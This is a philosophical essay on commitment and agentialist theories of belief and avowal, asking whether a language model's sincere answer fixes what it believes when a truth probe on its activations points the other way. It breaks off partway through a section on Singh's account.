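# Commitment theories of belief and whether a language model believes what it asserts

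## Belief, assertion and avowal, with two examples

Commitment theories of belief are views in the philosophy of mind on which believing something means being committed to its truth, in the sense of standing behind it. They compete with the more familiar view that a belief is a state inside the head that causes much of what a person says and does. The choice between them makes little difference when a person's words and conduct agree. When words and conduct conflict, some commitment theorists take what the person sincerely declares as the belief, and class whatever points the other way as a habit, a fear or a stray piece of information.

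Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give these theories a new application. Researchers can measure what goes on inside a model while it answers, and the measurements sometimes conflict with the answer. If belief is commitment, and commitment shows in assertion, then perhaps the assertion view is right: the answer determines what the model believes, and the conflicting pattern inside is only information that the model carries.

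### Believing, accepting, asserting, avowing

Philosophers count even mundane attitudes as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. A woman who reaches for the mug on her desk believes that there is a mug on her desk, even if she is thinking about something else. Most of the time, people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs. A man who finds plaid ties hideous still believes they are hideous during weeks when he never thinks about ties. Philosophers call the belief occurrent while he is having the thought and dispositional, or standing, the rest of the time.

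A disposition is a standing tendency to act, reason or feel in certain ways, and a belief normally brings several. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists two that most theorists recognise. A believer tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if the belief were true, so someone who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. She also treats what she believes as settled when she works out what else to think or do. Rival theories disagree about, among other things, whether belief consists of such tendencies or only usually causes them.

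Confidence comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and measure from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and on the standard account should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Even a credence close to 1 may not amount to belief. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

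Acceptance is taking a claim for granted for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A scientist may build years of research on a theory she doubts is literally true. A person can also believe something without accepting it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a ladder is stable but will not take it for granted until he has checked, because a fall would do him serious harm. People can usually decide what to accept, but they cannot in the same way decide to believe that the ladder is safe because believing it would be convenient.

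Assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts "There is beer in the fridge" with asking whether there is any, wishing there were, and telling someone to put some in. Saying a sentence is not enough to assert it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella sellers in the street" has not claimed that it is raining, and an actor who says on stage that he works in the biology department has not claimed to work there. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, use a classroom case. A teacher asks Robin to read out the line on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin reads it and adds "but I don't believe that". This is fine, since reading aloud requires only that she say what is on the page. If she had said the same thing in her own voice, as a claim about the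 gate, it would have been absurd, even though both halves could be true. Philosophers call this absurdity Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore, and the usual explanation is that a person who asserts something represents herself as believing it.

A speaker is ordinarily called sincere when she believes what she asserts, and the philosopher Bernard Williams held that a sincere assertion is simply the direct expression of a belief. In a thinner sense, a speaker is sincere when she answers in earnest, meaning that she takes up the question, tries to get it right and has no wish to mislead. The two senses nearly always go together in people, but we need to distinguish them here, for a reason explained at the end of this section.

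Avowal, roughly as Moran (2004) defines it in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, is answering a question about one's own belief by answering the corresponding question about the world. Suppose a friend asks a traveller, "Do you believe the train will be late?" The traveller looks at the departure board and the snow on the line, concludes that the train will be late, and says "Yes, I do". She has avowed her belief, and in doing so has committed herself to its truth. She could instead have noticed that she had packed a second book and told her sister not to wait up, and inferred that she must be expecting a delay. That would be attribution, which means ascribing a belief to someone, oneself included, on evidence such as behaviour. Her sister could have made the same inference from the same facts, but only the traveller can avow the traveller's belief.

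### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculating units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives philosophers the following account of how it works. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer using the other tokens, so that "it" in a sentence about a class and a student is linked to the right one. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "To be or not to", most of the probability might go to "be". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the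 network again, until the answer is complete.

The weights come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developers run the network over text, often trillions of words of it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next token. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions. Posttraining turns it into an assistant. The developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses, then use human rankings of its outputs to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. An assistant's "yes" therefore depends partly on what people have written on the subject and partly on which answers human judges preferred. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from pretraining that a trained model only predicts tokens, because a system's training objective doesn't fully describe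 what the system can do.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that if a network has attitudes such as belief, the active ones would lie in its activations and the standing ones in its weights. He grants that it is highly controversial whether AI systems believe anything.

Researchers can also turn an answer into a number. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a common method, in which the model judges a statement by choosing between A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and researchers divide the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. The same calculation works for "yes" and "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72, "no" 0.08 and other tokens the remaining 0.20, the score for "yes" is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The software will output "yes" nine times as often as "no" if it draws tokens at random in proportion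 to their probabilities, and every time if it always takes the most likely token.

This 0.9 is the probability of a word, not of a claim. "Yes", "Certainly" and "It did" can all express the same claim, but the model divides probability among them. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Keeling and Street that no one has a reliable way to derive a credence in a proposition from the probabilities of tokens. Whether a model's output is assertion at all is also open to dispute. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) offers the term "quasi-assertion" to those who doubt that a model decides or intends anything but think that its sentences pass on information much as a person's do. This report will use "assert" for now, without settling that question.

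### What a truth probe measures

An internal representation here means a pattern in a model's activations that carries information about something. Researchers look for one such pattern with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones.

To build the classifier, researchers collect statements they already know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label them accordingly. They feed each statement to the model, which stays unchanged throughout, and record the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. They then fit a weight to each number in the recording so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. Finally, they test the classifier on statements that were not used to fit it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses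 70 per cent of each set of statements for training and the other 30 per cent for testing.

To get a score between 0 and 1, the researchers pass the weighted sum, z, through the logistic function:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of zero gives 0.5, a sum of about 2.2 gives 0.9, and a sum of about −2.2 gives 0.1. Tran (2026) uses this function to compute the probe score in *Not One Belief*, but trains the probe to predict whether the model's own answers are correct.

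A score of 0.1 means that the classifier rates the activations for this statement as much more like those of the false statements in its training set than those of the true ones. If the new statement is of the same kind as the training statements, and the scores match the actual frequencies, the score can be read as a one-in-ten chance that the statement is true. It does not measure how firmly the model believes anything. People labelled the training statements according to facts about the world, so the classifier learns whatever in the activations correlates with those labels, which may be something other than truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a probe that confidently classified statements as true or false when they were neither. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a model always answers truthfully, its output coincides with the correct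 answer, so a probe trained only on such cases may have learned to detect either one.

Researchers can also extract information from a model that the model doesn't use, because a probe can succeed on a pattern that plays no part in producing the answer. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers have to interfere with a pattern and see whether the output changes accordingly to show that the model uses it.

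### The shop owner and the 0.9/0.1 model

Two examples, both invented, put these ideas to work.

A friend asks a shop owner whether her business is sound. She thinks about her regular customers and the good run before Christmas, concludes that the shop is doing well, and sincerely says that the business is sound. But she leaves every letter from the bank unopened, while she reads the rest of her post on the day it comes.

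Her answer is an avowal, because she reached it by considering the state of the business. The letters are grounds for attributing the opposite belief to her, because people who think their affairs are in order do not usually avoid their bank. That inference could be wrong, since she may once have had a humiliating interview there and now dread any letter from the bank.

In the other example, a user asks a language model whether a certain bridge opened before 1900. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and prints "yes". A researcher then applies a truth probe to the claim that the bridge opened before 1900, and the probe scores it 0.1 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Suppose that the probe did well on its test statements, so the score can't be dismissed as noise. The example doesn't specify when the bridge opened because it concerns what the model believes, and beliefs can be false.

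Both numbers are computed from the activations of the same network, so the probe's 0.1 need not come from somewhere deeper than the 0.9. The network's last step produces the 0.9, which is the probability of a word. A classifier that a researcher added produces the 0.1, which measures resemblance to labelled examples. The two conflict only if both are signs of what the model takes to be true. Tran doubts that such numbers all measure the same thing, because in his experiments four measures of confidence disagreed with one another on the same conversations.

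Leaving letters unopened is something the owner does, and her friend can point it out and ask her why. She may then open the drawer or change her mind. The probe score, by contrast, is a measurement taken from the model, which has done nothing in the example except answer the question. Because of this difference, a conclusion about the owner may not apply to the model.

Still, both cases raise the question of which of the two signs, if either, fixes what the speaker believes. A sign can be evidence of a belief without fixing it, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but does not make anyone feverish. Nearly everyone can agree that the owner's words and her unopened letters are both evidence about her state of mind, but there is dispute over what her belief consists in. It might consist in what she says, in whatever keeps her from the letters, or in the whole pattern of her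 conduct, in which case there may be no plain yes or no answer about what she believes. In the model's case, a sceptic can also answer that it has no beliefs for either number to measure.

### The two halves of the assertion view

The assertion view identifies a speaker's beliefs by what the speaker says. In the bridge example, it implies that the model believes the bridge opened before 1900, regardless of the probe's result. This conflates the claim that the model asserts this with the claim that the model believes it, and the two claims need different support.

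The sufficiency claim is that a model that sincerely asserts p believes p. Under this claim, the "yes" would be enough for belief. The exclusion claim is that an internal state contrary to what the model asserts is not a belief, so the pattern behind the 0.1 would be only information.

Neither claim follows from the other. Someone could accept that the "yes" is enough for belief and add that the pattern behind the 0.1 is also a belief, so that the model believes both that the bridge opened before 1900 and that it did not. People seem to hold inconsistent beliefs fairly often, and the sufficiency claim doesn't rule this out for models. A sceptic could accept the exclusion claim but reject the sufficiency claim, because they think neither the answer nor the pattern is a belief. To establish sufficiency, one has to show that a model's answer has whatever makes a person's avowal count as belief.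 To establish exclusion, one has to show that nothing of the kind a probe detects could be a belief when it conflicts with the answer. This is a claim about internal states, so an account of answering is not enough to establish it.

The word "sincerely" could also make the sufficiency claim trivially true. If a sincere speaker is by definition one who believes what she asserts, then a model that sincerely asserts p believes p, and the claim would hold even if no model had ever been sincere. For the claim to have content, "sincerely" must mean only that the speaker is answering in earnest. The model must be taking up the user's question, as opposed to playing a character, reciting a text or following an instruction to mislead. The "yes" about the bridge and the shop owner's answer are both stipulated to be sincere in this sense.

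## Knowing one's own belief by making up one's mind

In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, someone asks a woman whether she thinks there will be a third world war. She normally answers by thinking about armies, alliances and governments, just as she would if asked whether there will be such a war, rather than by looking inside herself. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to a question about the world.

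The two questions are about different things, and she knows it, since a war might be coming even if she believes that none is. Her method is puzzling because the state of the world's alliances is poor evidence of what she believes. Yet her answer is usually right, and it would be odd to ask her for evidence of her belief.

Agentialists hold that we know our own beliefs through our ability to make up our minds for reasons, not by observing ourselves. On this account, the woman can answer by thinking about war because her conclusion about war is her belief.

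### Moran's argument

Richard Moran gave the best-known version of agentialism in the 2001 book that his *Precis* summarises. He starts from an ambiguity in the sentence "I don't know what I want". The speaker may have a definite desire that he hasn't recognised, in which case he needs to discover something about himself, or he may not have formed one yet and need to make up his mind. Moran calls a question about oneself theoretical when a discovery would answer it, and deliberative when a decision or commitment would.

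A person takes the deliberative stance towards her belief when she treats "What do I believe about this?" as "What am I to believe about this?" She answers the second question by working out what is true, which is why people answer Evans's question by thinking about alliances. Moran claims only that the question of what to believe always makes sense and that a person's beliefs are answerable to it, not that people reach most of their beliefs by explicit deliberation.

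This way of answering works only if the belief is in some sense up to her. Moran means that once she has weighed the reasons and reached a conclusion, she doesn't have to do anything more to believe it. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, contrasts this with working on someone else's beliefs, where she would have to take steps and see whether they worked. She still can't believe whatever she likes. She could describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt if a teacher set this as an exercise, but she couldn't believe on request that Rembrandt painted it, because she can believe something only for reasons that bear on its truth.

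Sometimes a person's attitude doesn't match her conclusion. Moran's main example is a patient in psychoanalysis. Her analyst's interpretations and her own reactions convince her that she believes a certain man betrayed her. But when she considers what he did, she concludes that he did not betray her, or she can't tell whether he did. So she can say "I believe that he betrayed me" as a report on her psychology, but she cannot avow the belief, and she won't say "He betrayed me."

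Moran then asks whether better evidence about herself would fix this. He imagines that she gains immediate and unfailing knowledge of all her attitudes, including those that show only in dreams and passing thoughts, and that nobody else could know them this way. He thinks she would still lack ordinary self-knowledge, because she would be reading her own mind much as a telepath might read a stranger's. If a friend proved to her that the man had done nothing wrong, she could agree and add that this had no bearing on whether she believed he had done wrong.

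Moran thinks that reply shows a flaw in the belief itself. If she can't find out what she believes about the man by thinking about him, then the facts about him probably don't sustain the belief, and learning more of them is unlikely to change it. Being able to avow a belief therefore matters to its rationality, as well as being a convenient way to know about it.

### What Burge and Boyle add

Tyler Burge reaches a similar position by starting from the obligations of a rational person. Gertler reconstructs Burge's argument in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*. Rational people ought to keep their beliefs in line with their evidence. Doing so sometimes requires them to examine those beliefs critically, and they cannot examine beliefs they don't know they have. Since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, rational people must be able to know what they believe.

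So far this is compatible with the idea that people observe their own minds. David Armstrong, who thought that we know our mental states through a self-scanning process in the brain, could agree that nobody counts as rational unless this process works. Burge therefore needs the stronger premise that critical reasoning requires knowing one's beliefs without relying on observation.

Burge gives the example of a juror who believes that the defendant is guilty. The juror realises that the evidence is weak, but he still holds the belief and has to look for a way to get rid of it. Burge argues that this is not critical reasoning. In critical reasoning, he argues, seeing that a belief lacks support dislodges it at once, because the person reviewing the belief and the person holding it share a single point of view. The juror knows of his belief only as he might know of an object in front of him.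 Burge concludes that rational people are entitled to their judgements about their own beliefs, meaning that they have a warrant they need not be able to explain, and that this entitlement comes from their responsibilities as reasoners.

Matthew Boyle, who also traces self-knowledge to rational agency, considers a case in which self-knowledge seems to come from observation. Krista Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who catches herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. Lawlor thinks Katherine can infer from these promptings that she wants another child. Boyle replies that they are signs of a desire that is only starting to form. Katherine presumably wants to know whether she could wholeheartedly decide to have another child, and she has to settle that question because there isn't yet a fact for her to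 discover. Naomi Kloosterboer points out that Katherine might want another child and still decide against it for the sake of her career, so an account of how she decides doesn't yet explain how she knows what she wants.

### Beliefs that a person cannot avow

Moran thinks people can believe things they cannot avow. If he did not, his theory would support the exclusion claim, at least for people. He describes the patient's attitude as a belief throughout. He also considers whether her inability to avow it is a reason to stop calling it a belief, and answers that we would need some reason to let one piece of evidence, the avowal, outweigh everything else that came out in therapy and in her life.

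Moran is more explicit when he discusses Georges Rey, who proposed that "belief" covers two kinds of state, much as "jade" covers two kinds of stone. Rey calls the beliefs a person declares "avowed" and those that explain her behaviour "central". Moran objects that if these were different kinds of thing, they could not conflict. The patient could avow that nobody betrayed her and have a central belief that somebody did, with no conflict between them. But the two plainly do conflict, and Moran thinks we can make sense of that only if both are beliefs in the same sense.

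The exclusion claim is open to a similar objection, since it also puts the contrary state in a separate category. A woman carrying a newspaper that contradicts her opinions has no inner conflict as a result. A defender of the exclusion claim could accept that the same is true of a language model. That may be right, but it would need a separate argument, which Moran doesn't supply.

In his replies, Moran lists several sorts of belief that a person or animal can have without being conscious of them. Nearly everyone believes that cars are not edible, though few have ever had the thought. Someone's beliefs about the way home may be more like a map than a sentence. A cat stalking a bird has a belief about where the bird is, though it can't avow anything. He also discusses a person who senses, without having put it into words, that her brother is her parents' favourite, though she would say otherwise.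 Here, he writes, the avowed belief may be the one that needs correcting. He also accepts that attribution sometimes gives a person better-confirmed knowledge of herself than avowal does, and predicts her behaviour better.

On Moran's account, a belief that its owner can't avow is still a belief, though an impaired one. He treats the link between belief and avowal as a norm, and something can fall short of a norm that applies to it, just as a broken promise is still a promise. Some of his remarks do sound like the opposite view. He writes that being a believer at all means being committed to the truth of various propositions, and that if a person's belief doesn't settle a question for her, nothing does. A reader could easily infer that the patient lacks the belief, because for the patient the question isn't settled against the man.

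His argument about the patient therefore goes only this far:

1. A person has ordinary first-person knowledge of a belief only if she can avow it.
2. The patient cannot avow that the man betrayed her.
3. So she lacks ordinary first-person knowledge of her belief that he did.

It does not follow that she lacks the belief. People ordinarily know where their legs are without looking, but a man who has lost that sense still has legs. To conclude that the patient doesn't believe the man betrayed her, we would need the further premise that a person believes only what she can avow. The exclusion claim would follow from that premise. Someone who sincerely asserts p cannot at the same time avow that p is false, so no state of hers that represents p as false could be a belief.

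The cat and the inedible car are reasons to limit the premise to questions a speaker has considered and can answer. The patient is still a counterexample, because she has considered whether the man betrayed her. The premise is also about what belief is, whereas agentialism is a theory of how we know what we believe. The premise would therefore have to come from a theory on which belief is itself a commitment, such as those of Akeel Bilgrami, Annalisa Coliva, Pamela Hieronymi and Keshav Singh.

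Moran gives the sufficiency claim only qualified support. Normally a person's conclusion is her belief, so her avowal is true. But he discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who thinks about the ruin ahead of him and declares that he won't gamble tonight. Nobody believes him, because he has said this before and gambled anyway. Moran says the gambler isn't speaking from knowledge, since what he says isn't even true. The example concerns an intention, but Moran thinks avowals of belief are answerable to evidence in the same way. If a man is known to waver on some question, other people can reasonably ask him to consider his record before he announces what he believes.

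### Whether observation would do as well

Gertler defends the empiricist view that self-knowledge rests on empirical grounds, such as introspective evidence or a reliable way of forming beliefs about oneself. She agrees with agentialists that treating a belief as a commitment is different from noticing that one has it, but she denies that this difference requires a non-empirical kind of knowledge.

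Gertler develops Burge's example into two jurors. Both know that they believe the defendant is guilty, and both come to see that the evidence is weak. One immediately stops believing it. The other still believes it, so he repeatedly imagines the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. Gertler compares this second juror with Sebastian Gallegos, a US Marine who lost an arm in Afghanistan. To bend the elbow of his new mechanical arm, Gallegos had to think about contracting a muscle he no longer had. She supposes that before the injury he would simply have saluted when he saw an officer come in. With the new arm, he has the same reason to salute but must first do something else to make the arm move.

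Gertler says that a person occupies the agential position on an action when she can do it directly on the basis of her reasons. The juror who drops her belief at once is in this position, and so was Gallegos before his injury. Being in this position doesn't depend on how a person knows about what she is changing. Before his injury, Gallegos could have checked in a mirror where his arm was and still raised it directly. Similarly, a juror could learn of her belief by introspection and still give it up as soon as she saw that the evidence was poor.

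Burge would answer that this makes the link between the juror's criticism and her belief a brute causal fact, which might not have held. Gertler replies that a causal link can also be rational, provided it makes the belief follow the evidence as it should. People quite often keep beliefs they know to be unsupported, so the link does seem able to fail.

Moran gives agentialists another reply. If a person had to check her past record to find out whether her conclusions usually become her beliefs, she would be treating her own reasoning as a process that might or might not influence her. It is hard to see how she would still be making up her mind. Anyone who deliberates must assume that she will believe her conclusion. Moran holds that this assumption entitles her to answer questions about her beliefs by thinking about the world.

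This seems correct as a description of deliberation. But an assumption that people can't avoid making may not give them knowledge if it is often false. In *Agency and self-knowledge*, Gertler illustrates the worry with a father, Roy, whose daughter wants a loan to open a restaurant. He knows that most restaurants close within a year. But he loves her and wants her to succeed, so he gives this too little weight, overrates her cooking and doesn't think about her lack of business experience. He concludes that the restaurant will probably do well. Roy can say what he believes by considering the restaurant, as Evans described, but his hopes determined what he counted as a reason. A belief can therefore be transparent even when the person has little rational control over it.

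Neither side of this dispute supports the exclusion claim. Burge and Gertler disagree about what kind of self-knowledge critical reasoning requires, but both describe the stubborn juror as still believing that the defendant is guilty after he has judged that the evidence is weak.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Agentialism has more trouble with standing beliefs, which a person holds without deliberating about them. Suppose someone asks a man whether he believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a question he hasn't thought about for years. If he investigates afresh, he may form a new belief without learning anything about the old one. If he consults his memory, he seems to be observing himself. According to Gertler, agentialists draw this contrast themselves. In her example, a person who tries to recall her past statements about the decline of liberal democracy treats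 her opinion as an inert fact to discover, and anyone else who remembered those statements could discover it the same way.

An agentialist can answer that memory preserves the commitment. The man recalls, as a fact about Australia, that Canberra is the capital. He doesn't have to recall anything about himself, such as having once said or thought so. He is ready to stand behind the belief and would give it up if someone showed him that he was wrong. This answer fits Moran's own description of a person's beliefs as the extent to which her mind is already made up. If the man's mind is already made up, he can say what he believes without making it up again.

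The answer is plausible for beliefs that come to mind as facts when someone asks, but it raises two problems. First, the man has probably forgotten how he learned about Canberra, so he can't review his original reasons, and making up his mind may describe only how the belief began. Second, something must have kept the commitment in place while he slept or thought about other things. Whether this was a stored state or a set of dispositions, it existed without any act of avowal. An agentialist who gives this answer can't dismiss a contrary state merely because it is stored and unavowed.

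### When conduct doesn't match the avowal

Agentialists usually argue from simple beliefs, such as beliefs about rain or the chance of war. Their critics say avowal is a poor guide to the attitudes that matter most in a person's life. Eric Schwitzgebel uses himself as an example. He says he values his family over his work, but he leaves for work early, comes home late and takes more pleasure in his growing reputation than in his son's success at school. He thinks cases like this suggest that people know their own central values poorly, and that the overall pattern of what they do is what counts.

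Kloosterboer defends avowal without denying that words and conduct often diverge. She argues that a pattern of conduct can't serve as evidence until someone has decided what belongs to it. Katherine, for example, has to recognise her feeling as envy and then judge whether it reveals a wish for a child or only a bad day. She can treat any single reaction as evidence, but not all of them at once, because sorting them requires some view of what matters. Kloosterboer concludes that Katherine must avow at least some of her attitudes before she can use the others as evidence.

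She also distinguishes not knowing one's values from not living up to them. If a man gets up to make green tea and makes lapsang souchong instead, an onlooker can't tell whether he made a mistake or changed his mind, and has to ask him. Similarly, a father who neglects his family may be wrong about what he values, or he may know what he values and fail to live up to it. Only someone who has a value can fail to live up to it. Kloosterboer adds that if the father never regrets the neglect and won't answer any criticism of it, he isn't failing to live up to a value, because he has no commitment left to live up to.

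This second argument assumes that avowing a value commits a person to acting on it, and Kloosterboer acknowledges that it may not persuade critics who reject this assumption. Her argument about evidence doesn't need the assumption and seems stronger, but it shows only that we can't understand a person without their avowals, which could still sometimes be false. She also treats contrary states as more than information. She discusses Casey Doyle's example of a passenger who judges that flying is safe but is afraid at take-off. She argues that the fear conflicts with the judgement because the fear is also a stance on what is true and what to do about it.

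### The shop owner

An agentialist will say that the shop owner knows in the ordinary way that she believes her business is sound, by making up her mind about the shop. But if her friend points out the unopened letters, she might say, "I suppose I must think it's failing." Like the patient, she would then accept on the evidence that she has a belief she can't reach by thinking about the shop. Moran would allow that she may have this belief, but also that she may not, since the letters might show only that she dreads the bank. Kloosterboer would add that she may believe the business is sound and be failing to act like someone who does. Asking her might help to tell these possibilities apart, and so might watching what she does after an accountant has checked the books and found them in order.

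The letters also cast doubt on how she reached her answer. By leaving them shut, she keeps evidence about the state of the business out of her deliberation, much as Roy kept his daughter's inexperience out of his. She answered by considering the world, but only the part she was willing to look at. An agentialist can criticise her for this, because she is responsible for what she believes. But agentialism doesn't settle whether she also believes that the business is failing.

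## Belief as a commitment the believer makes

Whether the shop owner also believes that her business is failing depends on what a belief is. On the commitment view, she believes something if she is committed to its truth, even if her habits and feelings conflict with it. But philosophers who hold this view mean different things by "commitment", and they would disagree about her unopened letters. Those discussed here all think that the believer takes on the commitment herself, whereas Robert Brandom treats it as a status that speakers give one another.

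### Levi on commitment and performance

*Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999) gives the example of Jones, who is certain that Bill is the father of Joe. If someone asks him, he says so, and when he plans a party for all of Bill's children he invites Joe. Levi thinks we might mean any of three things when we say that Jones believes this. The first is that he is committed to it, which for Levi is a kind of obligation. The second is that he has at least some of the tendencies in speech and action that fulfil the commitment. The third is that he is displaying one of those tendencies now, by answering a question or having the thought.

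Jones can have the commitment without the tendencies. This happens when he learns that Joe is married to Sue. It follows that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, so Jones is now committed to believing that too. But he may not have worked it out, and he might hesitate if asked. When he does work it out, he gains some new tendencies, but his commitments stay the same.

Levi calls the whole body of a person's commitments her state of full belief. If a claim belongs to it, she is committed to ruling out the possibility that the claim is false. This is stricter than giving the claim a probability of 1. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game is still going after n tosses is 1/2^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the probability that the game will eventually end is 1. But an endless run of tails is still possible, so a careful person will not fully believe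 that the game will end.

For Levi, a person is committed to her firm convictions and whatever follows from them. She fails to live up to a commitment when she lacks the tendencies that go with it, perhaps because she has forgotten something, can't follow a long calculation or is too upset to think. She still has the commitment, and she ought to do what she can to improve. Levi compares a state of full belief to an equilibrium in economics. The state describes how a person would think and act if she met all her obligations as a believer. Nobody does, so he doesn't expect it to predict behaviour well.

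According to Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, Levi wanted this distinction because he thought people should be able to justify changing their minds. If beliefs were only tendencies to respond to stimuli, people wouldn't have enough control over them for this demand to make sense. A commitment is more like a promise, which a person can decide to make and then fail to keep. Olsson doubts that this solves the problem, because committing to a belief matters to inquiry only if it makes a person more likely to have the corresponding tendencies, and a philosopher who thinks beliefs are responses to stimuli will deny that it does.

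Levi's theory does little to support the assertion view, because it allows a person to be committed to believing something she sincerely denies. Suppose the shop owner is certain that she has missed three loan payments and that no shop survives after missing three. She is then committed to believing that her shop will not survive, even while she sincerely tells her friend that it is sound. Levi regards such inconsistency as a breakdown, because the owner can't use inconsistent full beliefs to determine which possibilities to take seriously. But her answer to her friend doesn't cancel her commitment to believing that the shop will fail.

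### Bilgrami on commitments and urges

Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, thinks the word "belief" is ambiguous in the same way as talk of wanting. A man who says he wants a cigarette may mean that he feels an urge to smoke or that he thinks he should, and Bilgrami argues that these are different states, even if the man is in both. "Belief" can likewise refer to a disposition, which combines with desires to cause behaviour, or to a commitment. Someone who is committed to there being a table in front of her ought to believe that there is something in front of her, and that it will hurt if she runs hard into it, whether or not these thoughts have occurred to her.

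Dispositions and commitments differ in what happens when the expected behaviour doesn't appear. If a supposedly shy man keeps going to parties and chatting happily to strangers, we start to doubt that he is shy. A commitment, however, can survive any number of failures. According to Bilgrami, a person has a commitment as long as she would accept criticism and try to do better if she noticed that she had failed to live up to it. She might do so by training herself in the right habits.

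Bilgrami argues from this that sincere avowals are always true. When someone's conduct contradicts her avowal, he thinks the only way to tell whether she was sincere is to ask whether she would accept criticism of her conduct and try to change it. If she would, she has the commitment she avowed, so whatever shows that she was sincere also shows that her avowal was true.

This comes close to the sufficiency claim but relies on a demanding idea of sincerity. Suppose the shop owner answers her friend in earnest, then shrugs when the friend asks how the letters fit with what she has just said. If she isn't prepared to accept any criticism, Bilgrami would have to say that her avowal was not sincere. So answering in earnest is not enough for belief on his account.

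A readiness to accept criticism looks like a disposition too, since it is a tendency to respond in a certain way. Bilgrami allows that commitments may involve dispositions of this higher-level kind, but denies that they are nothing more. He supports this with what he calls a pincer argument, which combines ideas from G. E. Moore and Gottlob Frege. It runs as follows:

1. A person can know that she has every tendency to act in a certain way and still sensibly ask whether she ought to. She can't sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. So beliefs and desires are not dispositions by definition.
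2. An opponent may reply that they are dispositions as a matter of discovery, just as water turned out to be H2O. But someone who hasn't heard of the discovery can deny it without contradicting himself, so the word "belief" must have a meaning for him beyond the thing it refers to.
3. If that meaning is itself a matter of dispositions, the first step applies again. If it isn't, the opponent has given up the attempt to explain belief in terms of dispositions.

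The first step seems to show that an "ought" is not a disposition. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions can agree, and say that whether a person ought to have a certain belief is a further question, just as we can ask whether someone ought to have a certain habit. The argument therefore makes a better case that there are commitments than that beliefs are commitments.

Bilgrami uses the word "belief" for more than commitments, and his view doesn't require a narrower use. He says that a self-deceived person has two inconsistent beliefs and is unaware of one of them. So he would reject the exclusion claim for people, although he accepts something like the sufficiency claim.

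### Coliva's two kinds of belief

Coliva (2018), in *Précis*, develops this ambiguity into a theory of two kinds of belief. To hold a belief as a commitment, a person must judge that something is so, in light of evidence she has weighed or could weigh. She must also be able to accept criticism, or criticise herself, if she doesn't live up to that commitment. A belief as a disposition needn't come from any judgement, and she may be unconscious of it.

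The two kinds of belief also differ in whether we can hold people responsible for them. In *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, Coliva writes that we can hold a person rationally responsible for a commitment and for failing to live up to it, that is, for not bringing her behavioural dispositions into line with it. According to McGlynn's *Suspicious Minds* (2019), Coliva does not hold people rationally responsible for beliefs that are mere dispositions, because people do not directly control them.

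McGlynn asks why we should call both states beliefs, since the word might cover two different things, as "jade" does in Rey's comparison. Coliva replies that her two kinds have enough in common to be species of one genus, because a person with a commitment also has some of the behavioural tendencies that go with the matching disposition. McGlynn notes that she says little more about what they share. The overlap helps to explain how a commitment and a disposition could conflict, but a fear or a habit could conflict with a commitment in the same way.

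On Coliva's theory, the shop owner believes, as a commitment, that her business is sound. If the letters mean what her friend thinks they mean, she also believes, as a disposition, that it is failing. Someone who accepts the exclusion claim could use this distinction and reserve the word "belief" for commitments, but would have to explain why the dispositional kind shouldn't be called belief too.

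Coliva thinks a thing can carry information without knowing anything, and in reply to a reader's question about her theory she gives the examples of a gene and the rings of a tree. A disposition that keeps someone away from her post is different, because it affects what she does. So even if the tree doesn't know its age, it doesn't follow that the shop owner's disposition is mere information.

### From answerability to a normative power

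Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, asks what a person does when she commits herself to a claim. He begins with Pamela Hieronymi's account, which he thinks is right but incomplete. Hieronymi points out that we form some attitudes by settling a question. Someone who believes the train will be late has settled the question of whether it will be. She is therefore answerable for her belief, meaning it makes sense to ask her for reasons and to criticise her if they are bad. We may also ask what caused her headache, but we can't ask her to defend it.

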